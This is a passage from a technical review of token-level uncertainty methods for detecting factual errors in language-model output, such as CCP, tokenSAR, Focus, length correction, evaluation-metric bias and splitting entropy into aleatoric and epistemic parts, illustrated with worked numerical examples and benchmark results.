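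All the methods performed worse as Fadeeva and colleagues included more of each biography, from the first two sentences to the first five and then the whole text. They suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to more obscure ones. The share of supported claims did fall in the longer texts, but AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so more errors alone can't explain the decline. Later errors must also be harder to tell from correct claims. CCP declined along with the plain scores, so more freedom of wording or topic later in the text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

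Uncertainty about wording and topic therefore seems to explain only part of the failure. CCP closed 15% of the gap between the best plain score and a perfect AUROC of 1 for Mistral and Vicuna, 19% for Jais, and 9% for GPT-3.5. These figures probably understate the role of such uncertainty, because CCP removes it imperfectly. It considers only ten alternatives and one word at a time, and it relies on an entailment model that makes mistakes. Errors in the labels also prevent any score from reaching 1.

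Even a perfect correction for wording and topic choice would probably leave a large problem. In the matrix and DNA tasks of Amit and colleagues, the models had no freedom of wording or topic, yet token scores still often ranked individual items little better than chance.

### Later tests of the method

CCP also came first on MUCH, the benchmark of short answers in four languages. Dentan and colleagues adapted CCP to their small text fragments by giving the entailment model eight tokens on either side of each token. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for token entropy and 0.73 for token probability. The gain of 0.04 over entropy is at the low end of the gains Fadeeva and colleagues found for biographies. This is plausible because a very short factual answer leaves little choice of topic.

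The ranking was still too weak for many practical uses. CCP would catch 48% of the wrong claims if a user accepted false alarms on 10% of the correct ones, but only 23.5% if the user wanted four out of five flags to be right. CCP also did better in English than in the other languages, which Dentan and colleagues attribute to better entailment models for English.

Estimates of how much computing time CCP adds differ greatly. In MUCH, it added 124% to the time taken to write the answers, while plain scores added about 0.5%. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an increase of only 8% for CCP on biographies, or 3% with a smaller entailment model that worked just as well. Neither group's figures include the time a language model takes to split text into claims, so the difference must come from how the two groups ran the method.

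CCP did no better than surprisal in HalluEntity, with an AUROC of 0.57. HalluEntity used probabilities from models other than the one that wrote the text. This particularly hurts CCP, which depends on the alternatives the original model assigned probability to.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

Other researchers keep the plain probabilities but give more weight to the tokens that matter most. Duan and colleagues call their version SAR, for "shifting attention to relevance". They remove one token at a time from an answer and use a similarity model to compare the question and answer before and after. A token's relevance, R, is one minus the similarity. The token part of the method, tokenSAR, averages surprisal with these weights:

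tokenSAR = Σ surprisal(token) × R(token) / ΣR

For example, a model might answer a question about the ratio of mass to volume with "density of an object". "Density" carries nearly all of the meaning. Suppose "of" has a surprisal of 4 bits because the answer could have stopped after one word, and the other three words have 0.5 bits each. The ordinary average is 1.4 bits. If the words are weighted by how much they contribute to the meaning, with 0.70 for "density", 0.10 for "of", 0.05 for "an" and 0.15 for "object", the average drops to 0.85 bits.

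Duan and colleagues examined the model OPT-13b's answers to questions about short passages. Most tokens had little relevance, and together they accounted for most of the surprisal. This is partly because there were so many of them, so it doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token is more surprising than a relevant one.

The weighting had a limited effect on short answers. Across two sets of questions and four models, tokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for an ordinary average of surprisals and 0.675 for a simple sum. Full SAR, which also compares several sampled answers with one another, reached 0.724, so most of its advantage came from the comparison.

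Later results for tokenSAR are mixed. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), tokenSAR did not beat perplexity for any of six models on a set of short factual questions. For Llama-3-8B, tokenSAR scored 0.68 and perplexity scored 0.71. In MUCH, an adapted version of SAR beat entropy by only about 0.01 and added 22% to the running time.

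The definition of relevance works poorly for names. Yeh and colleagues give the example of "Santa Cruz", where removing either word barely changes the meaning because the other still identifies the place. Both words therefore get a low weight, although the whole name matters a great deal. Of the three scores whose mistakes they studied closely, SAR raised the fewest false alarms for most types of words but missed the most errors, particularly in names.

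### Keywords, rarity and attention

Focus comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, who based it on how people check facts. A careful reader looks at the important words, is suspicious of statements that build on doubtful ones, and takes into account what type of word is involved and how common it is. In the version that Yeh and colleagues tested, the score of a token is:

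Focus = keyword × (surprisal + 2^entropy + 0.9 × inherited uncertainty)

"Keyword" is 1 for words such as names, nouns and numbers, and 0 for everything else. This filter explains part of Focus's advantage in HalluEntity, where 36% of numbers, 34% of common nouns and 31% of proper nouns were false, compared with 12% of prepositions.

Before computing surprisal and entropy, Focus adjusts the probabilities for rarity. It multiplies each possible token's probability by a weight that is higher for tokens found in fewer documents, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.80 and "Donetsk" a probability of 0.20 after "He moved to", and their weights are 1 and 8. The adjusted probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67, and the surprisal of "Donetsk" falls from 2.32 bits to 0.58.

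This adjustment is a crude way to discount uncertainty about what to say next. It reduces the influence of common words such as "the", which often lead to a different kind of phrase. Unlike CCP, it doesn't account for synonyms, so "physician" and "doctor" would still count as competing alternatives, just as two different cities would.

Inherited uncertainty depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Focus averages the scores of the earlier tokens, weighting each by the current token's attention to it. A confident statement that builds on a doubtful one can therefore still receive a high uncertainty score. This helped with errors near the ends of sentences, where surprisal tends to be low. But correct words inherit uncertainty as easily as false ones, and Yeh and colleagues found that false alarms also increased towards the end.

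The attention weights may be part of the problem. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights, and Focus takes the highest weight across all of them. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that only a few heads are useful for detecting errors. In one example, a model answered "falcon" when it should have named gloves and a dagger. One head gave the preceding token a fairly high weight at each correct word, but a much lower weight at "falcon". Taking the maximum over all heads could easily hide such a drop.

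Focus is also hard to use in practice because many current systems run attention with FlashAttention, an efficient program that doesn't provide the attention weights Focus needs. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their comparison for this reason, despite its good results elsewhere.

### What uncertain tokens mark

Token uncertainty is often high at the beginnings of sentences and on names even when the text is accurate, as seen in the false alarms in HalluEntity. Yeh and colleagues conclude that surprisal and entropy are a poor basis even for a method like Focus.

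The pattern of uncertainty over a longer stretch of text may be more revealing than the uncertainty of any single token. *ShED-HD* (2025) trained a small neural network to detect false answers from the whole sequence of token entropies. It suggests that short bursts of entropy also occur in factual text, for instance when it covers complex ideas, while persistent uncertainty is more typical of false text. This would fit Fadeeva and colleagues' distinction, since a choice of words or topic is often settled within a token or two. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from which parts of the sequence the network weighted most, and these tended to be near the start of the answer.

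In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify the type of doubt at each token from the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before producing its output. Their categories are ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. In a preliminary test, they compared the states produced by pairs of prompts that differed in one type of doubt but did not name it. Translated into words, the difference for ambiguity pointed to "ambiguous", for conflicting evidence to "controversial", and for missing information to "cannot". A model's internal state may therefore contain information about the type of doubt that a single entropy value does not.

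Combining a measure of these types of doubt with average token entropy detected errors better than established methods on four reasoning benchmarks. However, Braun and colleagues didn't design the categories to separate doubt about facts from freedom of wording or topic. "Ambiguity", for example, covers vague and imprecise information, which is different from having two good words for the same profession.

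## What is lost when token scores are combined?

A short claim takes several tokens, and a biography takes hundreds. To rank claims or whole answers, a program must reduce the token probabilities of each one to a single number. Every simple rule for doing this can make a true claim look more doubtful than a false one.

### Product, mean and maximum

Multiplying token probabilities penalises length, and so does adding up surprisals, which ranks claims in the same order. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.60 for 10 tokens, 0.21 for 30 and about 2 in 10 million for 300.

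Part of this penalty is reasonable, because a longer claim often contains more details that could be wrong. But tokens that add no facts also lower the product. Writing "in the city of Warsaw" instead of "in Warsaw" adds three tokens, and if each has a probability of 0.95, together they lower the product by 14%.

Averaging the surprisals removes the penalty for length, but it lets many confident tokens hide a doubtful one. For example, a false claim with nine tokens at a probability of 0.95 and a wrong name at 0.20 has a lower average surprisal than a true claim whose ten tokens are all at 0.75, perhaps because each word had an acceptable synonym.

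| Rule | False claim | True claim | Looks more doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.06 | the true claim |
| Mean surprisal | 0.30 bits | 0.42 bits | the true claim |
| Maximum surprisal | 2.32 bits | 0.42 bits | the false claim |
| Minimum surprisal | 0.07 bits | 0.42 bits | the true claim |

The product and the mean always rank claims of equal length in the same order, and here both are wrong. A single low-probability token also changes the mean less in a longer text. In a 200-token answer where every token has probability 0.95, lowering one token to 0.20 raises the mean surprisal only from 0.074 to 0.085 bits. An answer with every token at 0.94 would have a higher mean, 0.089 bits, even though no token in it stands out as uncertain.

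The maximum surprisal, which is equivalent to using the minimum token probability, gets the example right. (The minimum surprisal reflects only the most probable token, and nearly every claim contains an easily predicted token such as "of".) But the maximum also flags any true name that was hard to predict. A correct film title with a probability of 0.10, in a list that could have started with any of several films, has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, which is higher than that of the wrong name in the table.

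The maximum also depends on length. Suppose 2% of the tokens in accurate text have a probability below 0.20, scattered at random. A ten-token claim then has an 18% chance of containing at least one, a 30-token claim 45%, and a 200-token answer 98%. The maximum also does not reflect the number of doubtful tokens, so a claim with one date at 0.50 gets the same score as a claim with two.

In experiments, the choice of rule makes a fairly small difference. *IUQ* scored claims from biographies by five open models, using maximum token entropy and perplexity, which ranks claims in the same order as mean surprisal. The maximum did better for all five models, but its average was only 0.64, against 0.62 for perplexity. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because one score uses entropy and the other surprisal. Villani and colleagues combined two rules for short answers, using both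 the mean and the maximum token entropy.

### Finding the tokens that belong to a claim

Before a program can combine the token scores for a claim, it has to decide which tokens to include. This is hard because the program that splits an answer into claims usually rewrites them as full sentences. From "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" it might produce "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in 1867". The model didn't write "Marie Curie" in that sentence, so those words have no token probabilities there. To choose the tokens, the scoring program must match each claim to words in the original sentence.

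The claims "She was born in Warsaw" and "She was born in 1867" share the words "She was born". Suppose "born" has a probability of 0.30 because the sentence could have gone in many directions, while "Warsaw" has 0.90, "1867" has 0.50 and the other words are certain. If each claim's score includes the shared words, the maximum surprisal is 1.74 bits for both, from "born", and doesn't show that the year is less certain than the place. If the scores include only "Warsaw" and "1867", the maximum is 0.15 bits for the place and 1.00 bits for the year. The product of the probabilities is lower for the year either way, and with the shared words included it is 0.27 for the place and 0.15 for the year.

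Another option is to skip the matching and have the model score the rewritten claim as if it were a new answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested three ways of doing this with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 50 biography prompts and 50 prompts from LongFact, split the answers into claims with GPT-4o-mini, and labelled the claims with an automatic fact-checking procedure. They then applied uncertainty methods designed for short answers in these ways:

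- Treat the claim as an answer to the original prompt, such as "Who is George Orwell?"
- Write a question that the claim answers, and score the claim as an answer to that question.
- Write such a question, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

Using the original prompt worked worst, which makes sense for token scores because a sentence about Orwell's schooling is an unlikely reply to "Who is George Orwell?" even if it is true. Having the model answer a new question generally worked best, and averaging over five questions usually beat using one. But that method also tests whether the model gives the same answer twice, so it no longer measures only the probabilities of the original text. It also needs several extra model calls per claim.

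Bakman and colleagues found that the methods still performed noticeably worse on long answers than on short answers to trivia questions. Among long answers, the methods did worse on LongFact, which covers a broad range of topics, than on biographies.

### Correcting for length

Bakman and colleagues credit the standard length correction to Malinin and Gales (2021), who divide the log-probability of a sequence by its number of tokens. The negative of this value is the mean surprisal. Tokens are not equally predictable throughout a text, so the correction does not fully remove the effect of length.

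Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured the remaining effect on translations, one-sentence summaries of news articles and solutions to school maths problems. They took 2,000 random items from each dataset and fitted a straight line to each score against output length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, using normalised lengths. A positive slope means longer outputs get higher scores.

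| Task | Summed surprisal | Mean surprisal | Mean token entropy | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| News summaries | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Maths problems | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Averaging reversed the bias instead of removing it. On summaries, the reversed slope was steeper than the original. On maths problems, longer solutions were right less often but had lower mean surprisal, so the normalised score moved in the wrong direction.

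A likely reason is that the start of an output is harder to predict than the rest. Suppose the first two tokens each have a surprisal of 3 bits and every later token has 0.2 bits. The mean is then 1.32 bits for a 5-token output and 0.31 bits for a 50-token output, even though the two outputs have the same surprisal at every position they share.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for this by fitting a line to the scores of other outputs from the same task and subtracting its prediction:

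corrected score = score − (a × length + b)

For example, the line might predict a mean surprisal of 0.50 bits for 20-token outputs and 0.30 for 100-token outputs. A 20-token output with 0.45 bits gets a corrected score of −0.05, and a 100-token output with 0.40 bits gets 0.10. The longer output now counts as more doubtful because its surprisal is higher than predicted for its length.

Removing the whole length trend from the uncertainty scores is enough for translation, where length is only weakly related to quality. In summaries and maths, the two are more closely related, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction as well. If long solutions tend to be wrong, this raises their uncertainty again. Fitting the second line requires examples with known quality.

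They evaluated the result with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how fast the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as a user discards the most uncertain ones. PRR is 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ordering. On maths problems, the correction raised the PRR of mean surprisal from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. It didn't help summed surprisal on these problems, where the trend with length was already in the right direction. On summaries, the average gains were only 0.01 to 0.03.

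In translation, the correction improved summed surprisal the most. On Llama's translations from Finnish, with quality measured by COMET, it raised the PRR of summed surprisal from 0.19 to 0.47. Mean surprisal already had a PRR of 0.52 on the same translations, and the correction did not change it. Much of the benefit therefore came from improving a score that averaging would also have improved.

Vashurin and colleagues did not test long factual answers, and their method gives one score per output. The method can't undo the dilution described above, because two 200-token answers get the same correction. The one with a single token at 0.20 therefore still looks safer than the one with every token at 0.94. A version that scored each claim separately would need to correct for the claim's length, and perhaps for its position in the answer.

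### When the judge also depends on length

Length can distort the evaluation of a score as well as the score itself. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested six uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets with four models of about 7 billion parameters. The models answered each question in one brief sentence. The study then compared seven automatic judges of correctness on these same answers, changing nothing else.

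Some of the judges count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. A common one, ROUGE-L (F1), finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

ROUGE-L (F1) = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "Charles Darwin". The answer "Charles Darwin" scores 1. "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin" is just as correct, but it scores 2 × 2 / (9 + 2), or 0.36. Many studies count any answer that scores below 0.5 as wrong, which would include the longer answer.

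Summed surprisal is higher for longer answers. If the judge that labels answers as correct or incorrect is biased against long answers, summed surprisal appears to detect errors when both the score and the labels merely reflect length. In an extreme case, half the answers are long, half are short, and length is unrelated to correctness. If the judge rejects every long answer and accepts every short one, word count gets an AUROC of 1 as an uncertainty score against the judge's labels, although its AUROC against the true labels is 0.5.

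Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They included answer length as a baseline "uncertainty method". It was competitive with real methods when the judge used word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it ranked last when the judge was a language model. The order of the real methods also changed, with large shifts for sequence probability and perplexity.

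To find out which judges to trust, the researchers had four people check each of 450 answers. The judges that agreed best with these annotators were Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model prompted to compare the answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency.

This kind of error is more harmful than the random label noise that Amit and colleagues analysed, which should not change how the methods rank. Errors that depend on length can raise one method's AUROC and lower another's, so collecting more data doesn't help. Santilli and colleagues traced the conflicting conclusions of two papers to this effect in *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, a forerunner of this study.

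A bias toward short answers may also have influenced the evidence for relevance weighting. According to Santilli and colleagues, Duan and colleagues judged answers by ROUGE-L (F1) with a threshold of 0.5. In their results, a simple sum of surprisals beat the average, as one would expect if the scoring favoured short answers. This doesn't prove that the bias affected the results, because the sum might really have been better on those questions.

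Studies of biographies mostly use people or language models, rather than word overlap, to check each claim. But Santilli and colleagues point out that other features of a text could also affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness judgment. They mention rare words, which can raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with a reference answer. In biographies, an obscure name could similarly have a low token probability and be missing from Wikipedia, so a true claim would count as both uncertain and unsupported. This would make token scores look better than they are.

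### Thresholds, prompts and mixed scores

Flagging errors also requires a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one kind of answer may not suit another. Bakman and colleagues tested 19 uncertainty methods for this problem. They chose thresholds to catch a given share of the wrong answers on 500 questions, then measured the share caught on 1,000 others.

With Llama-3-8B and the length-normalised score, thresholds chosen on TriviaQA to catch a target share of wrong answers missed that target by an average of 3 percentage points on other TriviaQA questions. Thresholds chosen on maths problems missed it by 10 points, so a user aiming to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch 70% or 90%. For GPT-4o-mini, the source of the threshold made little difference, with misses of 5.5 and 4.9 points. A small miss shows only that the threshold is stable. Even with random scores, flagging 80% of all answers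 would catch about 80% of the wrong ones.

Instructions to sound confident also made many methods worse at finding errors, while typing mistakes and earlier conversation had little effect on most. The decline was particularly large for scores based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini, for which Bakman and colleagues had searched automatically for the most damaging wording. Methods that compare several answers were less affected.

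Finally, Bakman and colleagues combined the scores from different methods, again on short trivia answers and maths problems. The methods use different scales, so one that produces large numbers can dominate the combined score. For Llama on TriviaQA, taking the maximum of the raw scores gave a PRR of 0.09, compared with 0.78 for the best single method. Putting all the scores on a common scale, using 100 example questions, raised the PRR to 0.76.

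Averaging the rescaled scores gave mixed results. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the average scored 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method, but for Llama on maths problems it scored only 0.62, compared with 0.72. A linear model that learned how much weight to give each method did better, scoring 0.75 on the same maths problems. But training this model and choosing a threshold both require answers labelled as right or wrong.

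## Does high entropy mean that the model does not know?

High entropy can be a sign of ignorance, but a question with many right answers produces it too. Suppose a user asks a model to name a French city, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 50 cities. The entropy is ln 50, or 3.9, and every answer the model might give is right. If the user asks for the birth year of an obscure engraver and the model hesitates evenly between ten years, the entropy is only ln 10, or 2.3, although at least nine of the ten answers are wrong. (Most research on this question uses natural logarithms. In bits, the two entropies would be 5.6 and 3.3.)

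Statisticians call the spread over French cities aleatoric uncertainty. More knowledge would not remove it, because several answers are acceptable. The spread over birth years is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A document such as a parish register could remove it.

Entropy can be high because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the text could reasonably continue in several ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates this with a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is nearly fixed, so any uncertainty there is epistemic. After "Vänern is", the text could go on to the lake's size, location or fish. A biography leaves more choices of topic and wording open than a trivia question does, so high entropy is a weaker sign of ignorance in a biography.

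### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard way to separate the two uncertainties treats the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, as unknown. Many different sets of parameters might fit the training text about equally well, and each set gives its own prediction. The total entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction, then splits into two terms, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out:

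H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(answer; parameters)

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains the mutual information as how much learning the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. If all the plausible models give the same prediction, learning which one is right doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero.

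Take two equally plausible models and a question with two possible answers, A and B:

| Model 1, A/B | Model 2, A/B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The entropy is all aleatoric when both models are undecided, and all epistemic when each is certain of a different answer. The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so a program given only the average cannot distinguish these cases. A token score has the same limitation because it uses a single distribution for each token.

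The formula can also misclassify ignorance, because mutual information detects only ignorance that makes the models disagree. Suppose the engraver's birth year appears nowhere in the training text. Every plausible model may then spread its probability over the same likely years. Since the models agree, the mutual information is close to zero, and the formula counts nearly all of the spread as aleatoric, even though the engraver was born in one particular year.

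Mutual information is also hard to compute. Researchers can train several small networks and compare them, but training several large language models is very expensive. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes.

### Asking again with an earlier answer

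In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) need only one model. They ask a question, add the model's answer to the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. The added answer should make no difference if the model has learned the range of right answers, but it may change the response if the model is guessing. They therefore measure the mutual information between successive answers, rather than between an answer and the parameters.

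For example, a model might be equally likely to give either of two answers the first time it is asked. The mutual information between its first and second answers is 0 if the second is still 50/50 whatever the first was, and 0.49 if the second repeats the first 95% of the time. The first answer has an entropy of 0.69 in both cases, so asking again provides information that the original distribution lacks.

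A high value is evidence of epistemic uncertainty only if correct answers are independent of one another. A model that has just answered "Lyon" might treat the repeated question as a request for a different city, which would make its answers depend on each other even without epistemic uncertainty. A low value is even less informative, because a model that is certain of a false answer will repeat it regardless of the prompt.

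*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading text in a prompt. In the paper's tests, the method did little better than chance on many questions with several right answers, the kind it was meant to handle.

### Disturbing the parameters

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, imitate a set of plausible models by adding small random numbers to some of one model's parameters. The procedure has four steps:

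1. The unmodified model writes an answer.
2. The program makes several slightly altered copies of the model by changing parameters in the attention layers.
3. Each copy computes a probability distribution for every token position in the existing answer, and the program splits the entropy at that position with the formula above.
4. The program adds up the aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty over all the tokens to score the answer.

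TokUR worked well on maths problems. The table compares its AUROC for detecting wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B with that of predictive entropy, an established score that needs no altered copies of the model.

| Test | Predictive entropy | TokUR, aleatoric | TokUR, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
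| DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The aleatoric part detected errors about as well as the epistemic part, so these results don't show that separating them is useful. If the aleatoric part measured only the freedom to continue in several acceptable ways, it should have been much worse at detecting errors. Part of TokUR's success may instead come from length, because it sums uncertainty over the whole solution, and Braun and colleagues point out that wrong answers to reasoning problems are often longer. DeepConf, a simpler method that combines the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, reached 0.83 on GSM8K without altering any parameters.

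TokUR was also less reliable on difficult problems. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 maths problems by how often another model failed to solve them. TokUR's AUROC stayed above 0.5 at every level of difficulty but tended to fall as the problems got harder.

On biographies, lower epistemic uncertainty went with less accurate answers. Zhang and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-3B answer FActScore prompts and used GPT-5-mini to check the claims. Without selection, 52% of the claims were supported. Keeping the half of the answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 62%, but keeping the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45%. Selecting by predictive entropy lowered it further, to 42%.

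The test used only one small model and ranked whole answers rather than the claims within them. Still, the score that is supposed to measure a lack of knowledge performed poorly. One possible reason is that random changes to the parameters do not resemble the differences between models that fit the training text equally well. Nothing in the procedure ties these changes to the facts that the model failed to learn.

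### Predicting what a larger model would know

Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model to approximate the ground truth, which is unavailable. If a small model is uncertain about the next token but the larger one is almost certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both are uncertain, they count it as roughly aleatoric.

They then tested whether the small model alone was enough to tell these cases apart. They ran LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorised the text. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, and trained a linear probe on its internal state to predict whether the larger model's entropy was near zero or in the same range. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model.

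With a 7-billion-parameter small model and a 65-billion-parameter large model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the small model's entropy. This gap shows that the internal state contains information that the entropy lacks. It doesn't show how much a probe would help on ordinary text, because restricting the test to a narrow range of entropies guarantees that entropy will do badly.

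The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, reached 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on computer code, so it doesn't depend entirely on Wikipedia's phrasing. But Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens for which the larger model's entropy was between near zero and the 2-to-3-bit range. When they included such tokens, the probe's accuracy on Wikipedia fell from about 85% to about 75%.

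Another method requires no training and resembles repeated prompting. The program builds a prompt from the original text followed by one of the small model's likely next tokens, a document separator, and the original text again. It does this for several candidate tokens and records the lowest resulting entropy. Entropy should fall if the model lacks a fact, because it will copy the token it was shown, but should stay high if several continuations are acceptable.

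A small model trained on artificial questions behaved this way, copying hints only when a question had a fixed answer and not when the answer changed at random each time. The method worked less well on real text. Its AUROC was 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy, and it failed on Pythia, another family of models, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54.

Both methods predict the larger model's confidence, not whether a claim is true. If neither model has learned the engraver's birth year, both will have high entropy at that token, and it will be labeled aleatoric. If the larger model assigns high probability to a wrong year, the token will be labeled as something the small model could have learned. The labels are therefore least reliable for the most obscure facts, where errors are most common. The experiments also used human-written text, so they did not test how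 well the probe finds false claims in a model's own answers.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues explain why ordinary uncertainty scores can work well on trivia. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p\*, which gives each right answer its proper share:

cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Unlike mutual information, this measure includes ignorance that every plausible model shares.

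When there is only one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and KL is −ln p(right answer). If the model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the right one has at most 0.5, so KL is at least 0.69. High entropy therefore guarantees substantial epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high when entropy is low, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, but this is rare if the model performs well on average.

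When a question has several right answers, high entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model does not know them. One of Tomov and colleagues' questions asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and their true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model with these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and a KL of zero. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has a lower entropy, 0.06, but a higher KL, 0.89, so ranking the two models by entropy puts them in the wrong order.

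They also prove that no formula using only the model's distribution can solve this problem. For any distribution over K answers, the KL divergence could be zero or at least ln K, depending on the true distribution. If a model gives two answers 50% each, its KL is zero when the true distribution is also 50/50, and 0.69 when only one of the answers is correct.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. If three models are asked for one part of the "fire triangle" and each puts all its probability on a different answer (heat, fuel and oxygen), their disagreement is as large as it can be. Yet all three answers are correct, and the average of the models' distributions is close to the true distribution.

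To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often Wikipedia supported each answer. They did this for 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024) and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two datasets with several valid answers per question. For comparison, they also used trivia questions with one answer. The table gives the range of results across six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The measure works like AUROC, and is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher KL gets the higher uncertainty score.

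| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Nonlinear probe of internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, removes uncertainty about wording but not about which of several right answers to give, so its performance fell along with that of the other scores. Mutual information fell furthest. It was the most consistent score on TriviaQA but did no better than guessing on MAQA. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores even tended to rank the models' errors backwards, and a confident prediction was usually a mistake, at least by this measure.

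However, this measure is stricter than fact-checking requires. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a large KL but never makes a false claim. The results therefore show that the scores can't measure how closely a model matches the true distribution, which is slightly different from failing to separate true answers from false ones. The true distributions are also debatable, because they assume that an ideal model would name Elsa twice as often as Anna because Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this assumption to be correct.

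Earlier evidence from *MAQA* does not rely on these distributions. *MAQA* tested models on listing all the correct answers at once, and AUROC fell when questions had several answers. The drop was larger on general knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, where most questions have a single answer once the ambiguity is resolved. There is therefore good reason to expect multiple answers to lower AUROC, though the size of the effect in ordinary biographies is uncertain.

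### Coins and dice

Token entropy is not a reliable measure of aleatoric uncertainty either. *Certain but not Probable?* compares token probabilities with known odds in ten scenarios, such as flipping a coin, picking a card and choosing a Shakespeare play. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each answered every prompt five times. All the answers were possible outcomes, but the models' token probabilities were far from the true odds.

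GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered "heads" to every coin flip and "4" to every die roll. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, but GPT-4.1's token entropy was 0.28 bits, and it gave "4" a probability of 0.96. Telling it that the die was fair lowered this probability only to 0.92. DeepSeek-Chat became more certain when asked for a card "uniformly at random", and gave the seven of hearts a probability of 0.99.

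The instructions did help in some scenarios. When GPT-4.1 had to pick a Shakespeare play uniformly at random, the probability of its choice fell from 0.66 to 0.20, and its entropy rose from 0.89 to 2.98 bits. An even choice among the plays would still have much higher entropy, at 5.29 bits.

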